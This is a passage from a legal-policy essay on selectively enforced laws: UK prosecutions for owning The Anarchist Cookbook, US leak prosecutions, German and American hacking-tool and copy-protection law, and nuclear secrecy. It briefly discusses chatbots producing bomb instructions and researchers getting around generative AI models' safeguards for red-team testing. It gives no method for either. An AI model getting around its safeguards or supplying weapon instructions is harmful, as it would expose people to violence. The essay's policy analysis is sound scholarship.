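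### Who is prosecuted over The Anarchist Cookbook

*The Anarchist Cookbook*, which contains bomb-making instructions, came out in 1971 and has sold more than 2 million copies worldwide. Newer versions are free online, and a buyer could get one on Amazon when Josh Walker went on trial for possessing the book in 2017, according to The Intercept's *How the U.K. Prosecuted a Student on Terrorism Charges* (2017). A great many people have therefore held some version of the text. The defendants in the best-documented British cases were a mixed group:

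| Defendant | What else the case involved | Result of the charge |
|---|---|---|
| Member of the neo-Nazi "Wolf Pack", 2010 | Link through his father to a plot to overthrow the government and poison people | Convicted |
| Bookseller, 2011 | Sold the book along with al-Qaeda manuals, taking $113,000 | Three years in prison |
| Mohammed Saeed Ahmed and Mohammed Naeem Ahmed, 2014 | Possession of an al-Qaeda manual and the magazine *Inspire* | Suspended sentences |
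| Roger Smith, 2017 | Explosives offences | Two years, served alongside his other sentences |
| Josh Walker, 2017 | No other charge; he had fought against Islamic State in Syria | Acquitted |
| Warren Sneddon, 2018 | An indictment with at least eight counts | Pleaded guilty |
| Daniel Creagh, 2018 | 56 allegedly counterfeit £10 notes | Acquitted |
| Barry Simpson, search in 2018 | A second manual, and internet searches about making bombs | Acquitted |

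The first two cases come from The Intercept. The Ahmed, Roger Smith and Sneddon cases come from *R v Daniel Creagh*, a 2018 note by Max Hill. Hill was then the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, a lawyer who examines how Britain's terrorism laws work in practice. Simpson's case comes from The Press and Journal's *Punk rock grandad weeps after being found not guilty of terror charge*. The list is not a fair sample for judging the conviction rate, because newspapers and lawyers have good reason to publicise an acquittal over a famous book.

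The convictions are evidence of how defendants are chosen, because most of those convicted had done something else that would interest the police, such as handling explosives or associating with violent extremists. Hill observed that prosecutors generally use section 58 as one count among several. He thought prosecutors could use it alone only where there was a clear case for trying someone on that charge.

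Walker's prosecution was unusual in this respect. He had spent about six months with the YPG, a Kurdish militia fighting Islamic State, and police arrested him at the airport when he returned. They later found a printed copy of the book in a drawer under his bed. He had downloaded it at Aberystwyth University in 2015 for a role-playing exercise in which students acted out a terrorist crisis. Afterwards, the students burned their papers at a beach party so that nobody would mistake them for a real plot, but Walker forgot the book.

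The prosecutor accepted that Walker was not planning an attack and told him in court, "I am not suggesting you intended to follow any of the instructions". The prosecution argued that a "radicalized" person might find his copy and use it. A Ministry of Defence explosives expert testified that the instructions were credible, but also that much of the information was in freely available books and academic literature. She had assessed explosives for 25 years but could not name a terrorist case that involved the use of the book when the defence asked for one. The jury acquitted Walker after about an hour.

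Her evidence considerably weakens the prosecution's theory. If a dangerous reader could buy the book on Amazon, removing the copy under Walker's bed would have hardly hindered that reader. The prosecutor answered that possession was a matter of "personal responsibility" and that the book's availability did not matter. This reading of section 58 is defensible, since the section has no exception for published books. But it also applies to anyone else in Britain who knowingly owns the book without a good excuse, and the authorities evidently do not pursue all of them.

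Selective enforcement describes the position of the book's ordinary owners better than a tolerated zone does, though their position somewhat resembles both. The authorities know that the book is on sale, could probably trace some buyers through a large retailer, and could start prosecuting without any change in the law. A tolerated zone would also have a clear boundary, which is missing here. The authorities prosecuted Walker even though he had no plot, no accomplices and no other charges, so an owner cannot be sure which part of his life might attract attention. Some owners also have a reasonable excuse and are not violating the law.

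### Whether the charge stands in for a suspected plan

Section 58 punishes possession of the information, and after *R v G; R v J* a jury can convict someone who had no violent purpose. But police often choose whose phone to search because they suspect violence. In some cases, though not all, prosecutors also use the charge in place of one for an attack they can't prove.

Sam Imrie, from Fife, Scotland, had threatened to set fire to the Fife Islamic Centre, according to CST, a British Jewish security charity. In October 2021 a court convicted him of encouraging terrorism online and of collecting information useful to terrorists. Neither offence requires proof that the defendant was preparing an attack, so such charges let the state punish someone who has threatened violence without proving a plan. The encouragement charge also addressed separate conduct, his online encouragement of terrorism.

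In other cases, prosecutors prove a terrorist plan as well as possession of manuals. Police investigating chemical purchases searched the home of Jacob Graham, a young man from Liverpool, in May 2023. In February 2024 a court convicted him of preparing terrorist acts, four section 58 offences and two counts of disseminating terrorist publications, according to Counter Terrorism Policing (2024). Possession charges can also fail before trial. Lawyers at Garden Court Chambers report that prosecutors offered no evidence on the four terrorism charges against their client Toby Shone, an alleged anarchist, shortly before his trial, though he pleaded guilty to drug offences.

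Walker's case does not fit the substitution theory well, because the prosecution said it was not alleging any plan. His time in Syria may have led the police to investigate him, but the charge depended on the supposed danger of the document itself.

The practical argument for a broad offence is that proof of intent often comes late. A person who has studied explosives but told nobody why may leave no evidence of a plan until he starts building. *The Terrorism Acts in 2024* (2026), by Jonathan Hall, a later Independent Reviewer, lists online inspiration and lone-actor plots among the features of terrorism that year. A lone attacker has no accomplices to inform on him and no conspiracy to infiltrate. A possession offence lets the police intervene when they find the manual, whereas the FBI had to draw out Smith's intentions through undercover conversations.

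Creagh's solicitors complained that section 58 allows a conviction even when the prosecution accepts that the defendant had no wish to help terrorists. Hill replied that it is not a strict liability offence, meaning one that requires no guilty state of mind. The information must be likely to be useful to a terrorist, and a jury must consider a reasonable excuse in nearly every case where the defendant raises one. The section 57 offence, which involves a terrorist purpose, is more serious. Hill also noted that the defence never asked the judge to stop the trial for lack of evidence, and he found nothing in the case to show that the law was defective.

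Those safeguards only partly answer the objection that guilt depends on who the reader is. Two people who would not hurt anyone might download the same manual out of curiosity. If one is writing a dissertation on terrorism, that person can rely on academic research, which the law lists as a reasonable excuse. The other must persuade a jury that curiosity is a reasonable excuse, and jurors may accept that more readily from a student with respectable friends than from a man with extremist posts on his phone. In Walker's trial, the defence used his service against Islamic State as evidence of good character. This probably helped him, though it did not affect how useful the book would be to a terrorist.

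Defenders of the offence can reply that the reader's identity is evidence of danger. A bomb manual is more worrying in the home of someone who has threatened a mosque than in a university library. This is a good argument for considering the reader's circumstances, but a weaker one for convicting someone without proof of a violent purpose. If the circumstances show such a purpose, prosecutors can often charge an offence that requires proof of it. Section 58 therefore adds most when the evidence of purpose is doubtful, and in those cases a jury is also most likely to convict a harmless person for seeming suspicious.

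The American law avoids much of this problem by requiring proof of intent or knowledge, so it covers fewer people. It could not have covered Walker, who gathered material for a student game and had no violent purpose. Politics can still influence who is prosecuted, as Austin's case suggests. But an American defendant can contest the government's suspicions directly, because the prosecution must prove them as part of the offence.

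### Instructions from a chatbot

Both laws predate chatbots that can write instructions on request. Hall warned in *The Terrorism Acts in 2023* (2025) that terrorists would exploit generative AI. He set out seven categories of possible harm and assessed whether existing terrorism legislation dealt with them adequately.

Section 58 seems to need little adjustment to cover chatbot users. It already covers electronic records and, since 2019, material that someone accesses online. A person who asks a chatbot for a workable bomb design and saves the answer is in much the same position as one who downloads a manual. The prosecution would still have to show that the answer gave practical assistance, which could be difficult if the chatbot got the chemistry wrong. But having asked for the design would make it harder for the user to claim not to know what the answer contained.

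The American offence is harder to apply because it punishes the person who teaches or distributes the information, not the one who learns it. It covers "any person", including companies, so a chatbot's developer could fall under it. But prosecutors would have to prove that the developer intended the answer to be used for a violent crime or knew that this particular user planned one. If no employee read the conversation, prosecutors would have little evidence of either. The case is less clear if the company's monitoring had flagged the user's plans and an employee had reviewed the warning before the chatbot gave further help.

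Chat logs may also reduce the need to guess at a reader's purpose. People often tell a chatbot what they are trying to do, whereas a printed manual does not record why its owner wanted it. A log in which a user names a target could support a charge that requires intent, and one about a university crisis game could support a defence of reasonable excuse. Users can lie about their reasons, though, and those who expect the police to read the log have a strong incentive to do so.

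## Tolerated violations by leakers and security researchers

Senior American officials who leak secrets to reporters can be more confident of avoiding prosecution than British owners of *The Anarchist Cookbook*, who cannot tell in advance which of them the police will pursue. The American government has prosecuted very few leakers in more than a century. The legal scholar David Pozen argues that officials tolerate leaks largely because they find them useful. Some of the work of security researchers who distribute hacking tools or break copy protection is also illegal or close to it, but prosecutors and companies often prefer to leave them alone because their work makes software safer.

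### Why so few leakers face charges

The US Espionage Act of 1917 provides for up to ten years in prison for giving national defence information to someone not entitled to it, and prosecutors can use about a dozen other statutes. *The Leaky Leviathan* (Pozen, 2013) explains that almost any deliberate leak of classified information to a reporter probably violates at least one of these laws. No court has accepted the defence that the government should not have classified the information.

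Yet in the 96 years after Congress passed the Act, the government brought only about a dozen prosecutions for leaks to the media, eight of them under President Obama. Pozen says the figure might be double that, depending on which cases one counts. Leaks are far more common. A Senate committee found 147 disclosures of classified information in eight newspapers in the first half of 1986. In a Harvard survey from the same decade, 42% of the senior officials who replied said they had at least once thought it appropriate to leak to the press, though the survey did not ask specifically about classified information. Pozen estimates that fewer than 0.3% of leaks led to an indictment, even counting only those that intelligence agencies reported to the Justice Department or that officials documented publicly.

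Officials know about these leaks because newspapers print them, but they often don't know who the leaker is, as with the silent draft resisters of the 1980s. The usual explanation for the low numbers is that leakers are too hard to catch. Pozen accepts that this is sometimes true but thinks it cannot explain decades of inaction.

Investigators did reasonably well when they tried to identify leakers. From 2005 to 2009, the FBI opened 26 investigations into leaks that intelligence agencies had reported, and it identified suspects in 14. It may have chosen the easier cases, so the success rate for all leaks would probably be lower. Investigators also rarely questioned reporters, who know their sources. Federal law gives reporters no clear right to refuse to testify, but Justice Department rules dating from 1970 told prosecutors to subpoena journalists only as a last resort and with the Attorney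 General's approval.

Officials also say a trial could expose more secrets. Congress addressed this in 1980 with the Classified Information Procedures Act, which lets judges substitute summaries for secret documents and hold closed hearings. Prosecutors first used it in a leak case in 1985 and won a conviction on every count. Even so, Pozen found no noticeable rise in prosecutions after the Act passed.

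Most leaks never reach a prosecutor. The Justice Department normally waits for the agency that suffered the leak to report it, and nearly all of these reports come from the CIA and the National Security Agency. When Pozen asked a dozen agencies for their records, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the inspectors general of the Energy and State Departments found no criminal referrals over media leaks. The commission and the Departments of Energy, State and the Treasury also found no records of disciplining anyone for one. The lack of disciplinary records is probably his best evidence, because an agency can suspend an employee or withdraw a security clearance without a trial or much publicity. If trials were the main obstacle to punishing leakers, one would expect agencies to use these penalties instead.

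### What officials gain from leaks

Pozen classifies disclosures by how far they were authorised. A "plant" is an anonymous disclosure that the White House authorised, and a true leak is one that nobody authorised. He coined "pleak" for the many disclosures in between, where it is unclear whether the official had permission.

Pozen's main example is the CIA's drone campaign in Yemen, which unnamed American officials discussed with reporters. Several articles said that the Yemeni government had agreed to the strikes. Pozen assumes for the sake of argument that the White House approved these disclosures. If so, the White House could inform the public and signal respect for Yemen's sovereignty without officially acknowledging a secret programme. Yemeni leaders also avoided an official American statement that might have embarrassed them at home. Officials also use anonymous disclosures for other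 purposes, such as testing the reaction to a proposal or fighting a decision that their agency opposes.

On this argument, a government that wants to plant information has reason to tolerate some leaks it dislikes, because a plant is most useful when readers cannot be sure that it is one. If the government punished every unauthorised leak, foreign governments and journalists could infer that any unpunished disclosure had official approval.

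The White House may still berate senior officials whose leaks go too far, exclude them from meetings or move them to obscure posts. Morton Halperin had to leave President Nixon's National Security Council staff after colleagues suspected him of telling the New York Times about the secret bombing of Cambodia. Such penalties work on people whose influence depends on access to the White House, but an analyst who never had that access has little to lose. Junior staff are therefore more likely to face prosecution. They also lack the protection of political appointees, who in many agencies can effectively decide whether to report a leak to prosecutors.

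If Pozen is right, leaking by senior officials meets Holland's tests for forbearance, because the government could enforce the law more often, prefers not to, and could change its mind. The evidence is weakest on what officials prefer. Pozen interviewed roughly two dozen current and former officials, mostly lawyers who spoke anonymously, and he acknowledges that he cannot directly establish the intentions of many of those involved. The records show that agencies rarely acted, but Pozen largely infers the reason.

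### Whether the government is unwilling or unable

In *Creaky Leviathan*, the political theorist Rahul Sagar accepts that officials benefit from plants and pleaks, but doubts that they choose to let harmful, unauthorised leaks go unpunished.

He first questions whether plants are violations at all. Presidents and some senior officials can arguably declassify information as they see fit, which would make any disclosure they approve legal. Plants would then be closer to exempt than tolerated, leaving fewer unpunished violations to explain.

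Sagar also doubts that true leaks provide much cover for plants. Informed readers can often guess the source of a disclosure by asking who benefits from it. After details of the drone programme appeared, Senator John McCain accused the administration of leaking to make Obama look tough. If informed readers can identify a plant anyway, the government would lose little by punishing the leaks that hurt it.

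Sagar thinks the better explanation is that law, technology and politics restrain the executive. If the Justice Department routinely subpoenaed American reporters, leakers would go to foreign publishers, as Edward Snowden did when he gave National Security Agency files to the Guardian. Lie detectors are too unreliable to identify leakers. When the department seized phone records from the Associated Press over a story about a bomb plot, the newspaper industry condemned the seizure rather than the story. Sagar argues that the department has stopped going after violators because it is attacked when it does.

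The two accounts are easier to reconcile when the reasons for not prosecuting are political than when they are legal or technological. A president who avoids leak prosecutions to escape bad press is under political pressure, but he could still order them, so his restraint is forbearance in Holland's sense. If investigators cannot identify the source or courts would throw out the case, the failure to prosecute is weak enforcement.

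Evidence from Britain partly supports Pozen's argument. Britain has no First Amendment, and the text of its Official Secrets Act seems to cover journalists who publish leaks. Yet Pozen counted only 12 people prosecuted for leak-related offences in the two decades or so after the current Act took effect in 1990. A British committee that examined leaks found that most came from ministers and their political advisers. American constitutional law therefore cannot fully explain why leak prosecutions are rare, though British governments also have to consider human rights law and hostile press coverage.

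### Why publishers are safer than their sources

Newspapers that publish leaked secrets have been legally safer than the people who supply them, although the Espionage Act's wording seems to cover both. In *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), the Pentagon Papers case, the Supreme Court refused to stop two newspapers from publishing a classified history of the Vietnam War. At least five justices suggested that the government might find it easier to prosecute a newspaper after publication than to stop it in advance. But in 1979 the government won a temporary order that stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb.

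Prosecutors have rarely brought charges for publishing leaked information. As of 2017, the government had never prosecuted a traditional news organisation for publishing leaked classified information, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Criminal Prohibitions on Leaks and Other Disclosures of Classified Defense Information* (2017). The closest it has come since was in 2019, when it charged WikiLeaks founder Julian Assange partly for publishing secret files. He pleaded guilty to a single conspiracy count in 2024, so no appeals court decided whether the Espionage Act can constitutionally punish publication alone.

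Pozen calls this difference the "source/distributor divide". Lawyers usually attribute it to the First Amendment and to the secrecy agreements that employees sign and reporters do not. Pozen adds that officials who rely on reporters to publish authorized leaks have a reason not to prosecute them. The divide also makes sense as a way to stop leaks at the source, because the government knows who holds clearances and can monitor their computers, and punishing one leaker may deter others.

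Publishers therefore rely partly on the law and partly on prosecutors' tolerance, and nobody knows exactly where the legal protection ends. Because these cases are untested, an editor cannot be sure that a court would protect the newspaper if prosecutors stopped tolerating publication.

### Leak cases up to 2026

Agencies have since reported more leaks. According to a government document that The Intercept (2021) obtained, they made at least 334 referrals during President Trump's first term, or about 84 a year. The average from 2005 to 2009 was 37 a year.

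Prosecutions have also increased, though there is no agreed total. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Federal Cases Involving Unauthorized Disclosures to the News Media* (2019) lists 65 cases, but it goes back to Thomas Paine in 1778 and includes matters that never led to charges, so its count isn't comparable to Pozen's dozen. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which last updated its list in September 2024, says that the Obama and Trump administrations charged more press sources under the Espionage Act than all earlier administrations combined.

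At least three more people have faced such charges in Trump's second term:

- Aurelio Perez-Lugones, a government contractor, allegedly sent classified information to a Washington Post reporter. A grand jury indicted him in January 2026, as Cole, Polantz and Voytek (2026), in *Justice Department charges ex-government contractor with leaking to Washington Post reporter*, report.
- Courtney Williams, a former Army employee, spoke to a journalist about sexual harassment and discrimination. The Freedom of the Press Foundation, an advocacy group, considers her a whistleblower.
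- Ian Brinksman, another contractor, allegedly gave intelligence reports to his girlfriend, who published a newsletter. The FBI arrested him on 23 October 2026.

The treatment of reporters has changed more sharply. In April 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi revoked a Biden-era policy that gave journalists more protection from government searches, the Arizona Daily Star reports. In January 2026 the FBI searched the home of Hannah Natanson, the reporter in the Perez-Lugones case, and took her phone and computers. Prosecutors had not charged Natanson or the Post when they indicted Perez-Lugones later that month. In May, Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche said that prosecuting leakers was a priority and that reporters "should not be surprised" to receive subpoenas, according to ABC News' *Todd Blanche says media 'should not be surprised' if they're subpoenaed* (2026).

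The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Leak hunting with legal orders* (2026) counted the Justice Department's subpoenas, warrants and other legal orders against journalists and news outlets:

| Period | Legal orders |
|---|---|
| Trump's first term | 9 |
| Biden administration | 13 |
| First 18 months of Trump's second term | 15 |

Only one of the Biden-era subpoenas concerned a leak, compared with nearly all the orders in Trump's second term. But the department withdrew at least 11 of the latest 15 under pressure from judges. Seven of those concerned New York Times reporting on the security of a jet Qatar gave Trump. *Government withdraws subpoenas of 3 reporters for The New York Times* (Sisak, Tucker and Neumeister, 2026) reports that the government admitted legal errors.

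These events support Pozen's claim that the department's restraint toward reporters was largely voluntary, since an Attorney General could relax it without a new statute or court ruling. Political attitudes also seem to affect how many leakers the government pursues. Pozen suspected that prosecutions rose under Obama because his White House had stopped discouraging them, and Trump's appointees have gone further by openly demanding them. In February 2026 the Homeland Security secretary, Kristi Noem, said she would refer a "prolific leaker" for prosecution, according to Axios' *Trump admin crackdown on journalists' sources "chilling," press groups say* (2026). Records that Pozen had obtained from her department suggested that it had made at most five such referrals in its history.

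The withdrawn subpoenas support Sagar's view. The administration wanted to question reporters and had dropped much of its own restraint, but it still backed down in court. Fear of losing before a judge evidently limited what prosecutors could do.

The ease of tracing leakers also seems to matter more than Pozen's theory suggests. The Federation of American Scientists attributed part of the rise in prosecutions under Obama to sources' electronic traces. In the Brinksman case, the FBI cited phone records, database logs and badge swipes, according to The Standard's *US accuses government contractor of leaking classified info to girlfriend's Substack*. Police arrested Perez-Lugones before they searched Natanson's home, so they did not need her devices to find him. Pozen predicted that prosecutions would stay rare even as leakers became easier to identify. They are still very rare compared with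 near-daily leaks, but the increase suggests that some leakers had avoided prosecution because they were hard to trace.

Sagar's account therefore fits junior leakers fairly well, while Pozen's fits senior ones better. None of the three recent defendants was a senior official speaking for the White House. Earlier cases also suggest that senior officials are treated more leniently. David Petraeus, a former CIA director who gave secret notebooks to his biographer, received probation in 2015. General James Cartwright pleaded guilty to lying to the FBI in a leak investigation, and Obama pardoned him before his sentencing. Rank may protect officials less once they fall out with the president. In 2025 prosecutors charged John Bolton, Trump's former national security adviser and later a critic, over notes he had allegedly sent to relatives.

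### Germany's ban on hacking tools

Officials have less to gain personally from security researchers than from leaks, but governments depend on the researchers' work. Testing whether a network is secure usually requires attacking it, and administrators and intruders can use the same program to guess weak passwords. A ban on hacking tools can therefore make defensive work illegal.

Section 202c of Germany's criminal code, passed in 2007, punishes people who prepare certain computer crimes by making, obtaining or distributing a program whose purpose is to commit them. The law implements the Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime but omits the convention's explicit exception for authorised testing, and researchers worried that a court might infer a program's purpose from what it could do.

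Some of them stopped distributing their work before anyone had tested the law. Phenoelit, a hacker group, removed its tools from its German website, and the developers of KisMAC, a program for testing wireless networks, shut down their site in Germany. They over-complied if the law did not cover their tools, but in 2007 they could not be sure whether it did.

Others tried to provoke a test case. A computer magazine filed a criminal complaint against the government's information security agency, which had pointed users to a password cracker called John the Ripper. The editor of another magazine, *iX*, reported himself to prosecutors for distributing security tools on a disc. Prosecutors declined to proceed in both cases, even though they knew who had done what. This does not prove that they tolerated a violation, because they may have concluded that nobody had broken the law.

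The Federal Constitutional Court largely settled the question in May 2009. A security company's manager, a university teacher and a computer user had challenged section 202c, and the court rejected their complaints as inadmissible because the law did not put them at risk. It held that a program falls under the section only if somebody developed or modified it intending to commit one of the listed crimes, and only if that intention is outwardly recognisable. A program's suitability for crime is not enough. Someone who obtains actual malware to test a client's system with the client's permission also lacks the intention to prepare a crime.

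Makers of dual-use tools did not need toleration after 2009, because the court had interpreted the statute as not covering them. The ruling had a similar effect to the intent requirement in the American bomb-making law. It also came without researchers first going through years of prosecutions that might have clarified the law.

The ruling covers only tools, and researchers can still be prosecuted for using them. In 2021 a freelance programmer looking into a customer's software problem found a readable password in a program from the firm Modern Solution. The password opened a database with information on about 700,000 shoppers. He reported the flaw, but a court in Jülich fined him €3,000 in January 2024 for the separate offence of unauthorised access, and a higher court upheld the conviction that November. The Justice Ministry published a draft exemption for security research the same month,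 but the governing coalition collapsed before parliament could pass it.

### America's ban on breaking copy protection

Section 1201 of American copyright law, which Congress passed in 1998, bans breaking the digital locks that control access to copyrighted works and supplying tools designed mainly to break them. The tool ban applies even if the user wants to do something that copyright permits, such as quoting a short clip from a film. Copyright owners can sue over either activity. The government can prosecute only people who act wilfully and for commercial advantage or private financial gain, so copyright owners do most of the enforcing.

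In 1999, Jon Lech Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, released DeCSS, a program that removes the encryption on DVDs. Film studios sued the publisher of the hacker magazine *2600* for posting the program, and in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) a federal appeals court upheld an order barring him from posting or linking to it. The court agreed that computer code is speech, but said that Congress could regulate what the code does.

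The studios won the case but failed to suppress the program, and software that does the same job remains easy to find. Supporters printed the code on T-shirts and turned it into a haiku. David Touretzky, the Carnegie Mellon professor who later hosted a copy of Sherman Austin's website, collected such versions online to show how hard it was to separate a program from a description of it. Norwegian courts acquitted Johansen twice in 2003.

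The first criminal prosecution concerned electronic books. FBI agents arrested the Russian programmer Dmitry Sklyarov in Las Vegas in July 2001, after he spoke at a hacker conference about weaknesses in Adobe's e-book format. His employer, ElcomSoft, sold a program that removed the format's restrictions. Adobe had complained to the FBI, but within a week of the arrest, after protests, it called for his release. Prosecutors continued anyway, later let him go home in return for testimony, and tried the company instead. A jury acquitted ElcomSoft in December 2002.

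The arrest frightened researchers more than the acquittal reassured them, because Sklyarov had spent weeks in custody for work that was legal in Russia. Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten had already withdrawn a paper on flaws in music protection that spring, after the recording industry warned him of legal liability. He presented it in August, after the industry said it would not sue.

In 2007, a key for AACS, the system that protects high-definition film discs, spread too widely for rights holders to punish everyone who published it. Somebody had extracted the key, a number short enough to type from memory, and the organisation that licenses AACS sent letters demanding its removal. When the news site Digg deleted posts that contained the number, users posted it thousands of times, and on 1 May Digg's founder announced that the site would stop deleting it. The licensing body does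 not appear to have sued Digg or its users. Instead it revoked the key, so that newer discs no longer worked with it. This protected future films more effectively than suing thousands of people could have, though it did nothing for discs already on sale.

### Exemptions for research and the 2024 refusal

Congress expected section 1201 to block some legitimate uses, so it lets the Librarian of Congress grant exemptions every three years on the advice of the Copyright Office. In 2015 the Librarian approved an exemption for good-faith security research that covered consumer devices, cars and some medical equipment. The Librarian renewed and widened it in later rounds.

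These exemptions cover only people who break a digital lock and do not legalise supplying others with the tools to do so. The statute's own exceptions for some encryption research and security testing are narrow. A researcher may therefore be allowed to unlock a device, while the person who gave her the software can still be sued.

In 2024 researchers asked for an exemption to test generative AI models for bias, harmful output and other problems that do not count as ordinary security flaws. They feared that getting around a model's safeguards or an account ban might violate section 1201. The Justice Department's computer crime section wrote in support of protecting such research, but the Copyright Office recommended against the exemption, and the Librarian of Congress refused it that October.

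The Copyright Office reasoned that most of the problems came from AI companies' control of their own platforms, not from section 1201. This was probably right about hosted models, because a developer that dislikes a researcher's questions can suspend the account, and a copyright exemption would not oblige it to restore access. But refusing the exemption also left researchers without a clear defence if a company claimed they had broken a digital lock.

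### Why rights holders leave violations alone

Tim Wu's 2008 article *Tolerated Use* defines tolerated use as infringement that a copyright owner may know about but does not act on. Wu gave several reasons why owners often do nothing. Suing may cost more than it recovers, the owner may want to keep customers' goodwill, or the infringement may make the original work more valuable. A fan site that copies pictures from a television series can attract viewers to the series.

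All of these reasons apply to security research. Suing every Digg user would have cost the AACS licensing body too much, and Adobe had to consider its reputation among programmers. A researcher who reports a flaw also gives the manufacturer information it might otherwise have to pay for. Many companies now pay for these reports through "bug bounty" programmes and promise not to sue researchers who follow the rules.

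Toleration by companies is more fragmented than toleration by a government because each company decides for itself. A researcher who is welcome at one company may receive a legal threat from another. A company may also tolerate harmless research until it is embarrassed by a serious flaw that a researcher publishes, then sue the researcher for the same conduct it had accepted before.

### When prosecutors publish the policy

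In May 2022 the Justice Department announced that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. That law bans unauthorised access, not the distribution of tools, but these researchers often risk violating both it and section 1201. The policy covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm. It excludes anyone who looks for flaws to extort money from the owners.

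The department took much of this definition from the copyright exemption. A researcher who meets the definition under section 1201 has a defence in court, but one who meets it under the hacking law has only the department's instruction to its own prosecutors, which creates no rights that a defendant can enforce.

| Person | What protects them | Defence in court? | Who can withdraw the protection |
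|---|---|---|---|
| American official who leaks with White House approval | Prosecutors' inaction | Possibly, if the official could declassify the information | The administration |
| Maker of a dual-use hacking tool in Germany | The 2009 reading of section 202c | Yes | Parliament or a later court |
| Researcher who breaks a digital lock under the US exemption | The three-yearly exemption | Yes, while it lasts | The Librarian of Congress |
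| Supplier of a tool for breaking digital locks | Rights holders' inaction | Only under narrow exceptions | Any affected rights holder |
| Good-faith researcher who accesses an American computer without permission | The 2022 policy | No | The Justice Department |

Research that breaks the hacking law but meets the policy's terms is still a tolerated violation, as was the young immigrants' presence under Obama's published deportation policy. Publishing a policy only makes the limits of toleration clearer. The Commerce Department similarly announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, an export rule on chips and model weights that was still formally in place.

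A published promise not to prosecute protects researchers less than an exemption would, because a new administration can quickly withdraw it, as Bondi's 2025 decision on the government's public rules on reporters shows. Researchers could begin a long project under one policy and finish it under another. The promise still offers some protection, since breaking it would be embarrassing and unfair. A prosecutor who charged a researcher for conduct that the policy plainly covers would have to explain why to superiors, and perhaps to a sceptical judge.

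The policy also binds only federal prosecutors. State prosecutors can still apply their own hacking laws, and companies that suffer enough loss can sue under the federal hacking law. The policy protects the search for security flaws, so it may not cover some research on AI models. For example, it may not protect someone who gets around a chatbot's access controls to measure whether its answers are racist.

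## Secrecy enforced on insiders in nuclear and virus research

The American ban on sharing nuclear weapon information applies to everyone, but the government enforces it almost entirely against people who work with the secrets. It knows who they are, and it can end their careers without a trial. Its one serious attempt to use the ban against journalists who had never held a clearance failed after six months.

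Research on dangerous viruses has no comparable secrecy law. When two laboratories reported in 2011 that they had made bird flu spread through the air between mammals, officials had to rely on research grants, the cooperation of journals and, in the Netherlands, an export licence.

### How the Atomic Energy Act works

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, whereas most secrecy rules leave information public until an official decides otherwise. The Act protects "Restricted Data", which the Code of Federal Regulations defines as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of the nuclear material used in them, and the use of that material to produce energy. The only exception is data that the government has declassified. A new weapon design is therefore secret as soon as somebody thinks of it, even a student with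 no government connections. Lawyers call such information "born secret" or "born classified".

Congress largely continued wartime practice. According to Arvin Quist's history *Security Classification of Information*, the Act moved nuclear energy from the Army to a civilian commission but kept the Manhattan Project's rigid controls on information. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) treats the Act as a precedent for classifying AI research. It recounts that physicists had started withholding papers even earlier, in 1940, including a measurement of a possible reactor material. German scientists got the same measurement wrong, switched to another material and never obtained enough of it. This is good evidence that secrecy can slow a rival, but only a few people knew the result, and they had all agreed to keep quiet.

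The U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data* makes it a crime for anyone who has the data, "lawfully or unlawfully", to disclose it with intent to injure the United States or help a foreign country, or with reason to believe that the disclosure would do so. The maximum sentence is life in prison for disclosure with intent and ten years for disclosure with reason to believe. A separate offence for current and former employees and contractors carries only a fine, but prosecutors do not have to show that the person had any reason to expect harm.

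Most of the pressure on insiders to keep secrets comes from their jobs. They must pass a background check to get a security clearance, and they sign agreements not to disclose what they learn. Many must also submit their writing for review before publication, often for life. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book he had published without review, although the government conceded for the purposes of the case that the book contained no secrets. Other agencies use agreements similar to the CIA's.

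Employers can act on much weaker evidence than prosecutors can. James Doyle, a political scientist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, published an article in 2013 arguing for the abolition of nuclear weapons. Reviewers at the laboratory had cleared it, but officials later decided it contained classified information and disciplined him. He lost his job in 2014. Doyle called this retaliation for his views, while the laboratory said it had laid him off for unrelated reasons.

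Insiders who go to prison have usually tried to help a foreign state. In conversations with an undercover FBI agent, Pedro Leonardo Mascheroni, a former Los Alamos physicist, offered to help Venezuela develop a nuclear weapon. He was sentenced to five years in prison in 2015. Jonathan Toebbe, a Navy engineer, tried to sell submarine reactor data to someone he believed was a foreign official, and in 2022 a judge sentenced him to more than 19 years.

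Secrecy rules are not fully enforced even against insiders. Theodore Hall, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, gave secrets to the Soviet Union. The FBI identified him from decoded Soviet messages around 1950 but never charged him, largely because using the messages in court would have exposed the code-breaking. Decades after working on the hydrogen bomb, Kenneth Ford submitted his memoir for review, and the Energy Department asked him to cut about 10% of it. He thought the material was already public, so he refused most of the cuts and published the book in 2015, apparently without penalty. Officials may have thought it would be foolish to prosecute an 88-year-old over decades-old physics, or that a trial would draw attention to the passages they wanted removed.

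Officials have rarely applied the Act to outsiders. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Privately generated restricted data*, only the Energy Secretary or the deputy could classify information that private people had produced without a government contract. They had to decide personally and in writing, then publish a notice. The department did this in 2001 for parts of a uranium enrichment process from the Australian company Silex Systems. The procedure is hard to reconcile with the idea that everything is secret from birth, and it suggests that officials preferred to decide case by case about outsiders.

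### The Progressive case

In 1978 *The Progressive*, a left-wing magazine in Wisconsin, commissioned Howard Morland to write about the secrecy surrounding the hydrogen bomb. Morland was a freelance journalist and former Air Force pilot who had little scientific training and had never held a security clearance. He wanted to show that secrecy was keeping the public out of the debate over nuclear weapons. He read encyclopaedias and textbooks, interviewed scientists, and toured weapons plants with the Energy Department's permission.

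The magazine sent the department a draft in February 1979 and asked it to check the facts. Officials answered that the article contained Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite it. When the editors refused, the government sued. Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary order on 9 March and an injunction on 26 March.

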